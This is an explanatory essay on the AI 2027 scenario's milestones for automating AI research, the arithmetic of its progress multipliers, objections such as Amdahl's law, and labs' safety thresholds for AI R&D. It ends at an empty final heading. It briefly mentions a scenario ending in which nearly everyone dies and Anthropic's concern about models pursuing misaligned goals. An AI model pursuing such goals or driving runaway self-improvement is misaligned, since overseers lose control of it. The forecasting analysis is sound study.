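# AI 2027's automated-research milestones and the measurement of AI R&D automation

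## What AI 2027 is and what it says about AI doing AI research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario, with specific dates, for a possible near future in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 as a website with a long narrative, running charts and a set of research supplements. In the story, a leading American laboratory automates programming in March 2027, automates the rest of AI research over the following months, and by December has a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story also includes an arms race with China and has two alternative endings, in one of which nearly everyone dies. Most of these events depend on the claim that AI will soon be able to do AI R&D itself, meaning the engineering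 and research by which AI developers build more capable models.

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit funded mostly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its director, Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that tried to narrate the next five years of AI development. Alexander was a volunteer on Kokotajlo's new project, and so not a neutral judge, when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the post had got nearly everything right so far. He also listed some misses. The post had predicted American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda it expected did not happen.

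Lifland, a competitive forecaster, described the team's process in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk (episode *50*, 2026). He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Larsen joined about six months later. Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them readable. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

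### The story and the forecasts behind it

Alexander complained in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that many readers had missed the five supplements, which he thinks turn a story into a researched argument. Two of them are directly relevant to automated research.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), produced with the forecasting firm FutureSearch, estimates when the leading AI company will first have a superhuman coder, which is roughly an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and cheaper. One of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do on their own. METR found that the length of the tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long they take humans, was doubling every few months. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes a superhuman coder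 exists in March 2027 and estimates how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Its median estimate is about a year, with very wide uncertainty.

The narrative's figures for computing power come largely from the compute forecast, which Dean finished early enough for the team to use. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff work influenced the spacing between milestones, but that otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. Kokotajlo and Lifland have a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, while in the story it arrives in December 2027. An error in the timelines model therefore does not by itself discredit the narrative, and the model could still be wrong if events match the narrative.

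### Why 2027, when the authors expected it later

The title has caused more confusion than anything else in the project. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still spread most of the remaining probability over the decades after it. The mode, or most likely year, is then 2027, but the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, is years later. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive much later.

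After allowing for factors outside their models, Lifland and Jurkovic report median forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for the FutureSearch group. Lifland's 80% interval runs from 2026 to beyond 2050. Yet 2027 was among the most likely years in every model. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch accepted that point in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* while arguing for a later date.

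AI 2027 uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 during most of the writing, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2031. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

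Newspapers later compared the team's old most likely year for AGI with its new medians, and so reported a bigger retreat than had taken place. The team corrected this in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The team had given less than even odds to AGI by the end of 2027, so if AGI has not arrived by then, that will be only weak evidence against their forecast. The scenario's many intermediate steps are more informative.

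### OpenBrain and its agents

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional lab invented to avoid singling out a real company. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. In the story, the AI agents of mid-2025, programs that carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question, are impressive but unreliable. A footnote gives their score as 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with humans. On OSWorld, a skilled non-expert scored about 70%, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent available when the scenario was written, scored 38%.

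OpenBrain then builds its next model, Agent-1, to be good above all at AI research, because the lab can move faster if it automates more of its own research. Coding suits this plan because the lab has a large body of its own code to train on, and a computer can automatically check whether a program works. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help.

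Each model then helps make its successor. Agent-1 helps train Agent-2, which by January 2027 is nearly as good as the best humans at research engineering (designing and carrying out experiments). At research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them, it is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help find the algorithmic advances that go into Agent-3, the superhuman coder of March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but research does not speed up in proportion because coding was not the only bottleneck. The lab therefore has Agent-3 build training exercises for the skills it still lacks.

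By June, most of OpenBrain's human staff have nothing useful to add, though the best researchers still contribute some taste and planning. Agent-4 arrives in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. Superintelligence follows three months later.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of this as guesswork, and the website version distinguishes the firmer part from the rest. Up to the end of 2026, the AI Futures Project mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, the trends are no longer straight because AI itself contributes to the research, and the authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster.

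### Where AI progress comes from

Modern AI models are large neural networks that gain their abilities by training on data. Developers can improve them by using more computing power, or compute, which they count in arithmetic operations. OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Agent-0, the story's 2025 model, takes 10²⁷, fifty times as many. Developers can also use better training algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute, or the same capability out of less. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of recent progress to compute and half to algorithms.

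Improving algorithms takes staff, who have to think of an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiment and interpret the result. Experiments also use compute, so a lab needs chips for finding better methods as well as for the final training run. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the research into choosing experiments and implementing them. They expect AI to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to check than a research judgement. They imagine teams that each do one small training run a week and write code in between. If an AI wrote the code instantly, the teams would still have to wait for the runs to finish and decide what to try next.

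### The feedback loop

If AI does part of the work of improving algorithms, the improved algorithms produce a more capable AI, which can do more of that work or do it better. AI 2027 focuses on software because this feedback loop is fast. A lab can use a better training method almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

Whether the circle feeds on itself depends on a contest between better researchers and harder problems. Easy discoveries go first, so each further gain costs more research than the last. Lifland explained to AXRP how a later version of the authors' model weighs the two, using a pair of quantities and holding the supply of chips fixed:

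- β is the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed to make software ten times more efficient, so that the same compute does the work of ten times as much.
- M is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that a lab gets back from such a gain, chiefly because a more capable AI has better research taste and learns more from each experiment.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 2. Each tenfold gain in efficiency then needs a hundred times as much accumulated research as the one before. If M is 1, the improved AI supplies only ten times the effort, so the next gain takes ten times as long and progress slows. If M is 3, effort rises a thousandfold and the next gain takes a tenth of the time. In general, each step lasts about 10^(β−M) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates when M is greater than β, until software nears any limit on its efficiency.

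Nobody has measured M directly. The team estimates it partly by asking people how far the best researchers at AI companies surpass the typical ones, and partly from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human skill in other fields. It estimates β by fitting the model to the history of AI since the 2010s. Lifland said the uncertainty in these estimates is large. He also said that the original timelines model left out diminishing returns when modeling AI-assisted research, which made its predicted progress too fast. Its replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved full automation of coding three to five years later, in good part because it assumes smaller speedups before that point.

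Compute also limits how much AI progress speeds up. In the scenario, OpenBrain's stock of chips keeps growing at its ordinary pace while its algorithms improve much faster, so overall progress speeds up only about half as much as algorithmic progress does.

### What one would see if the loop were starting

Kokotajlo has described using a concrete scenario by writing down a detailed trajectory, waiting, and checking whether events follow it. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used this method and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. But events can keep pace with the scenario even if AI has not begun to speed up AI research, because benchmark scores also rise when a lab buys more chips or hires more staff. Lifland thought that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had perhaps been tripling its research staff each year.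 A lab growing that fast should speed up even if AI helped none of its researchers.

People also disagree about what the benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on the compute, algorithms and benchmark results behind AI progress. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two forecasters can expect the same benchmark results and still differ by years on when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy for it.

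Evidence from inside the labs would be more direct, but in the scenario OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself for months, so the public sees the change late. The available measurements also have problems. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, METR's tasks were almost too easy for the best models, and METR was struggling to compare developers working with and without AI because hardly anyone would agree to work without it. Lifland had hoped that trends would become easier to trust as AGI came nearer, but he found that each one he might extrapolate was "looking a bit rough".

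The loop would appear as a difference between what a lab achieves in a week with its AI systems and what the same people, with the same chips, would achieve without them. In the scenario, a lab using AI in early 2026 makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would make in a week and a half without it. A lab can record what it achieves with AI, but what it would have achieved without AI has to be estimated with an experiment, a survey or a model.

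## The milestones and how the scenario turns them into speed

In AI 2027, a lab passes four capability milestones between March and December 2027, and each one speeds up the research that leads to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the milestones precisely enough to use in calculations. For each one, they estimated how much it would speed up research and how long humans would take to reach the next one without AI.

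### The four milestones

A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI that handles the coding side of AI research as well as the lab's best coder, but faster and in many copies. Using 5% of its compute, the lab must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy must on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the top human coder. Coding here includes setting up and running experiments, but not deciding which experiments are worth running. Because speed is measured by finished tasks, an AI that thinks only ten times faster but takes fewer wrong turns could still meet the requirement. In the story, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed.

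A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements across all of AI research, including choosing experiments. Coding is part of research, so an SAR cannot come before an SC. The two could arrive together if coding were the last missing skill.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is vastly better than the best human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland quantify "vastly" using the ratio of the value of the best researcher's work at the lab to that of the median researcher's. The AI must exceed the best researcher by the square of that ratio. If the best researcher were worth three median ones, a SIAR would be worth nine of the best. The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) applies a similar standard to every cognitive task and compares the AI with whole professions instead of one company's staff.

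The speed at each milestone is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks a lab would need without AI to make as much algorithmic progress as it makes in one week with AI. "Without AI" means without models made after 2024, although the lab may still run experiments on AI systems or train on text those systems have produced. The weeks include the time experiments take to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland also set the size of the workforce in the case without AI by projecting past growth, so that a lab can't raise its multiplier just by laying off people AI has made redundant.

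| Milestone | Date in the story | Forecast median (80% range) | Progress multiplier | Human-only, software-only years to the next milestone (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) |
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
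| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

The story and the forecast differ slightly in their multipliers as well as their dates. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-3 speeds up algorithmic progress fourfold in March 2027, rather than the forecast's fivefold. The multiplier rises to 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 with Agent-4 in September.

A multiplier describes speed relative to human research, and a high one may not last. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five or ten years, this faster progress would last only a few weeks.

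### From human-only years to months

The last column of the table gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of how many years a fixed group of human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next. They assume the group has a fixed stock of chips, does no bigger training runs, and doesn't use its newly built milestone system for research. Dividing each estimate by the progress multiplier converts it to calendar time.

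The step from SAR to SIAR takes 19 human-only years. At a constant multiplier of 25, that is 0.76 years, or about nine months. But the AI systems improve along the way, so the multiplier climbs from 25 towards 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially. If the multiplier grows by the same factor over each equal portion of the work, it stands at about 79 when half the work is done. Adding up the time for all the portions gives:

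19/25 × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) = 0.76 × 0.9 / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

That is about 3.6 months. The first half of the work takes 2.7 months and the second half less than one.

Their description is slightly ambiguous because they write of interpolating "over time". If the multiplier grew by the same factor in each equal stretch of calendar time, the step would take only 2.3 months, or about 0.19 years. The median in their simulation is 0.3 years, which fits interpolation by work done. Interpolation by work done also fits the next step, where 95 human-only years of work, with the multiplier rising from 250 to 2,000, take 0.16 years, the same as the simulated median.

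The three steps have medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months, yet the median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder. The difference arises because each step has a long tail, meaning some chance of taking many years, and one slow step is enough to delay superintelligence.

### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are mostly judgement. For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR, and a 25% chance that the lab would need new training exercises no more compute-intensive than the SC's, which humans could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the exercises would need much more compute, and a 30% chance that the gap would require new science. They guessed about five years for each of these last two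 cases.

The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a lab will have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches its median researcher. Humans alone would need about five more years to reach an SAR, so the total would grow from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The distance from SAR to SIAR is twice as great by definition, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34, which is a difference of about 19 years. If humans alone needed ten years instead of five to reach an SAR, the same rule would give 60 human-only years for the step from SAR to SIAR, and that step would last about 11 months instead of 3.6.

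The five-year case implies that each doubling of accumulated research doubles the value of the AI's labour four times. Tom Davidson, who published an economic model of AI takeoff in 2023, put this at two doublings in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. He based his estimate mainly on how much less compute newer algorithms need to match older results. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this undercounts abilities that older methods might never have reached with any amount of compute. Their objection is reasonable, but they acknowledge that such gains are harder to measure.

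The multiplier of 5 for an SC starts from a guess that coding would go about 100 times faster. Most of that gain would be lost to the other steps of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland then listed ways in which a lab could turn cheap coding into faster research:

- giving most of the compute to the best project for a while, since its team could now launch the next experiment almost at once (1.5 to 3 times faster)
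- designing smaller experiments (1.2 to 2)
- catching bugs and stopping failed runs early (1.2 to 2)
- testing more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5)

After a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, the product is 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

The same method gave 417 for an SAR, which the forecasters rejected as too high. They settled on 25 because two other methods, based on surveys, gave 26 and 24. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best. The factor came from a survey of eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The figure of 250 for a SIAR relies on the same survey. Respondents thought that better research taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as productive as one of median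 researchers. The square of 3.25 is roughly 10, and multiplying that by the SAR's 25 gives 250.

### Four kinds of speedup

Claims about how much AI speeds up AI research can refer to any of four quantities, and the same AI system can score very differently on each.

- Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' coding work.
- Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises the effective output of research staff over all their work, including planning and interpreting results.
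- The AI R&D progress multiplier is the resulting speedup in software progress, after the time spent waiting for experiments.
- Overall acceleration is the speedup in AI progress as a whole, which also depends on growth in training compute.

The difference between coding uplift and labour uplift already matters in practice. In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, Kokotajlo estimates coding uplift at 2, based partly on AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 for labour uplift. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI doubles coding speed, a week's work takes three quarters of a week, so the labour uplift is 1.33.

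The last conversion, from software progress to overall progress, requires a common measure. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a forecasting question about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, which they defined by the growth of effective compute (training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements). Even with that definition, some forecasters seem to have understood the question differently.

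Effective compute is the product of compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Let s be the share of ordinary progress that comes from software and m the progress multiplier. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace, then:

overall acceleration = s·m + (1 − s)

In the story's June 2027, the multiplier m is 10 and s is about one half, so overall progress is about 5.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project rounds this to about 5. At the story's early-2026 multiplier of 1.5, overall progress is only 25% faster. Tripling the overall rate of progress would require a multiplier of 5, the forecast's figure for a superhuman coder.

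The share s is uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. If those were the ordinary rates, s would be about 0.63, and a multiplier of 10 would make overall progress 6.6 times as fast.

Everything above 1 in this formula is AI-attributable acceleration, because AI's help with software is the only thing that changes.

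### Why extra labour buys less progress

How much labour uplift raises the progress multiplier depends on the supply of compute for experiments. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models software progress as the product of cognitive labour and the compute used to test new algorithms. In this model, better AI increases the labour but the compute stays fixed, so researchers have more ideas than they can test.

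Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrated the effect by imagining every researcher at a lab working 30 times faster. Each hour of a researcher's thought would then come with a thirtieth of the compute. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers thought a tenth of their compute would slow them to about 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier labs, whose work depends more on compute. For a thirtieth of the compute, they estimated 22%, so researchers working 30 times faster would make progress only 7 times faster. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8 times faster, but the poll is too small for the difference to matter.) They guessed that having 30 times as many of these faster researchers would only triple the rate of progress.

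METR's model uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics in which research output is proportional to labour raised to one power times compute raised to another. METR puts labour's share of the exponents' sum between 0.12 and 0.35. If the exponents add up to 1, doubling labour speeds up software progress by between 9% and 27%.

These figures are closer to Kokotajlo and Lifland's than they first appear. Their threefold gain from 30 times as many researchers corresponds to an exponent of 0.32, which is within METR's range. Their sevenfold gain from researchers who work 30 times faster corresponds to 0.57. Faster researchers help more than additional ones because some work has to happen in sequence, and METR's model does not treat speed separately. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether automating research will be more like adding researchers or making them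 faster.

In the earlier example, a coding uplift of 2 became a labour uplift of 1.33. With METR's exponents, that speeds up software progress by 3% to 11%. If software accounts for half of progress, overall progress is 2% to 5% faster. An engineer could therefore truthfully report that AI has doubled their coding speed even though the lab's rate of progress has hardly changed.

### The Amdahl's law objection

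Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup from accelerating part of a process. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and left the other 10% as it was, research would go only ten times faster. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, the speedup is about 1/(1 − f).

The blogger Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that the scenario's multipliers don't account for this limit. The forecast fits well over a century of human-only research into a few years, which would require AI to speed up nearly every research activity. These activities also include collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and checking models for safety, and some will be harder to automate than others. In a later exchange, Newman gave an example with 200 activities. If AI barely helped with ten of them, and those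 ten made up 1% of the work, progress could be at most 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simple version of this objection. They replied that the time a task takes today does not determine how much it will matter later, because a lab can change what it does. For example, if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI could not speed it up at all, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, since the lab would learn more from each one. Newman answered that research has too many parts for a gain in one to make up for delays in all the others. He also expected AI to develop good judgement about experiments well after it became skilled at carrying them out.

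Greenblatt replied more directly that, by definition, an SAR has to do the whole job of the best human researchers, so AI does not reach the milestone until it has mastered whatever skill would otherwise hold it back. An SAR would also do Newman's ten difficult activities 30 times faster, which would raise his limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

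This answers the objection for the period after an SAR exists, when research can be limited only by something that more or better labour cannot fix, such as scarce compute. But if an SAR must have every skill that might hold research back, it is harder to build than the name suggests. Newman was startled to learn that Greenblatt expected it to match humans at basically everything except vision. Their disagreement therefore moved to the human-only years, especially those between SC and SAR. Greenblatt thought that the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

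The reply is much weaker for the period before full automation. The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require the ability to choose experiments, so Amdahl's law still applies. If coding takes half of researchers' time, making it 100 times faster only about doubles the speed of an unchanged research process. To reach the forecast's multiplier of 5 without changing the process, coding would have to take up about 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland get to 5 because they expect labs to reorganise their research around faster coding, but they had no data on how well that would work.

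METR deliberately leaves out this kind of adaptation. In its model, AI never automates all the work, and humans remain the bottleneck on the rest. METR assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI R&D tasks in January 2026, which gives a labour uplift of between 1.33 and 2. At 99% automation the labour uplift is 100, but with a fixed supply of compute and exponents that sum to 1, software progress is only about 1.7 to 5 times faster. An AI that does almost all the work could therefore speed up a lab's software progress by no more than the multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland gave to a superhuman coder.

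The AI Futures Project has since moved some way towards this position, and its December 2025 model has smaller early speedups. In the mid-2026 update, one of its forecasters also made a quarter of the simulated takeoffs last at least six months, to allow for sequential steps that the model might have left out.

Newman suggested testing who is right before an SAR exists by looking at how speedups are spread across all the tasks in AI R&D. Even modest speedups would count against his objection if they reached a steadily wider range of tasks. Large speedups confined to the same few tasks, with humans supervising as closely as before, would suggest that the forecast is too optimistic.

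## Which evaluations came before AI 2027 and which it prompted

AI companies and independent researchers were measuring the automation of AI R&D well before April 2025, and AI 2027 relied on some of their results. The scenario mainly influenced later surveys and forecasting models, several of which its own authors helped make. AI companies run their evaluations for older and more practical reasons.

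### What existed by April 2025

- September 2023: Anthropic adopted a voluntary framework that links a model's abilities to safety measures. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version had a threshold for AI that could replicate and adapt on its own, but the company added one for AI R&D only later.
- December 2023: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track catastrophic risks. One of its four risk categories, model autonomy, included a model's ability to improve itself.
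- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, with machine-learning R&D as one of its risk areas.
- October 2024: OpenAI researchers released MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions. In the same month Anthropic added its AI R&D threshold.
- November 2024: METR released RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research-engineering tasks.
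- 19 March 2025: METR published its work on time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI models can complete.
- 31 March 2025: Anthropic divided its AI R&D threshold into two levels.
- 3 April 2025: The AI Futures Project published AI 2027.

Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's time-horizon trend in their timelines forecast, so in that case the measurement influenced the scenario. The scenario could also have influenced evaluations before it was published, because outside readers commented on it in advance. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks came before Lifland's first draft, which dates from early 2024.

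### The labs' thresholds

Anthropic's October 2024 threshold covered AI that could significantly advance AI development. The company worried that capabilities might then grow faster than it could evaluate them. In March 2025 it had two levels (Anthropic, 2026). A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. If a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

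In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Under the new wording, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities, which is a much higher bar because doubling research effort usually produces less than twice the progress.

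Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026. A model crosses the line if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic would also consider the line crossed if AI progress accelerated dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as it would otherwise expect.
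- They also improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI R&D. A sustained period here covers at least three generations of models.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years of progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress, or an AI R&D progress multiplier of 3 in AI 2027's terms. The scenario's multiplier passes 3 between early 2026, when it is 1.5, and March 2027, when it is 4.

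The two measures can still give different results, because the multiplier compares a lab using AI with the same lab without it, whereas Anthropic also requires progress to speed up over time. If research became harder just as fast as AI improved at it, the multiplier could be very high while the overall pace of progress stayed constant. Anthropic specified in July 2026 that this would not count, because such a trend might continue unchanged and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The drawback is that a lab could come to depend almost entirely on automated research without crossing that part of the threshold.

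Crossing it does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, run ambitious security projects and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It also recommends that any developer past this threshold make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do, but it does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make the argument, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections that it has not matched.

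OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, twelve days after AI 2027 came out, and made self-improvement one of three main categories. The revision was probably not a reaction to the scenario. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes OpenAI as continuing to monitor self-improvement, and twelve days is very little time for a large company to rewrite its main safety document.

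A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This tests labour uplift and is a much lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy models that reach its risk thresholds until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do if a model reached the higher "Critical" level, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI reported early evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a coming model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

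Google DeepMind's 2025 version keeps machine-learning R&D as a risk area and recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

All three companies had therefore committed to watching for automated AI R&D before AI 2027 appeared. Anthropic's changelog does not list AI 2027 among the reasons for its later revisions. The thresholds and the scenario developed in parallel, out of a similar worry.

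### Surveys and models after publication

Some later works are directly linked to AI 2027 because they openly build on the scenario or on its authors' later forecasting model. A work is partially linked if the scenario's authors contributed to it or are cited in it, but it was done for other stated reasons. Works on the same subject with no documented connection are classed as parallel.

AI Digest, which explains AI progress to a general audience, closed a survey on AI's progress during 2025 more than two months before AI 2027 came out. The survey asked people for forecasts, including scores on RE-Bench and four other benchmarks, and ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Epoch AI later wrote that the survey helped to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". But the survey page, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting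 Survey*, gives its motive as the debate over whether AI scaling was hitting a wall and whether AGI would come soon.

People who worked on AI 2027 were nevertheless close to the survey. Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. The account that moderates the survey's questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, "romeodean", apparently belongs to AI 2027 co-author Romeo Dean. The scenario and the survey share people and concerns, but the published scenario cannot have prompted the survey.

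The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, made the 2026 survey with AI Digest and described it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey covers uplift as well as benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Uplift is a useful addition because it is closer than a benchmark score to what the scenario predicts. But since the scenario's own team helped make the survey, it is poor evidence that AI 2027 influenced anyone else.

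The clearest effect on an outsider is the simplified timelines model by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, whose arithmetic appeared in the previous section. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model of December 2025 and reduced its 33 parameters to 8. He especially disliked how much that model depended on time horizons. One parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and Kwa found that changing it could move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. He thought rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range much more.

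Kwa's model has a simple curve for the share f of AI R&D tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/X)^v)

Here X is the effective compute of the best AI, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases with capability. Kwa guesses that effective compute has to grow 4.5- to 67-fold to raise f from 50% to 73%. At his starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so this would take 7 to 20 months. Labour uplift, or 1/(1 − f), would rise from 2 to 3.7 over the same period.

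Two reliable measurements of uplift, taken a year apart, would therefore reveal a lot about v, one of the two parameters that most affect the forecast. The other is how quickly software improvements become harder to find. To estimate f and v, Kwa suggests randomised trials, surveys of lab staff, records of people working with coding agents, and tests of whether older models can do the tasks people now assign to newer ones.

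This links the project directly to the AI Futures Model, but only indirectly to the AI 2027 scenario. The project was also small, taking Kwa about 15 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists it beside the organisation's larger studies of how AI speeds up software developers, but METR had already given its own reason for that larger programme. Its *Progress Report* (2025) says that each of its main lines of work will feed into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. The 2025 report does not mention AI 2027, so METR's wider programme can only be described as parallel to the scenario.

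Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 got far more attention than he expected but led to disappointingly few high-quality works that built on it. Some people submitted alternative scenarios, which he found less exciting than the team had hoped. He gave the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, as an example of useful "derivative work". He was describing how the index helped his team's forecasts, so the example does not show that AI 2027 led Epoch AI to create it. He also thought that many people were entering AI safety because of AI 2027. The scenario could strongly influence their later research even if they do not cite it.

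### A proposal to look beyond benchmarks

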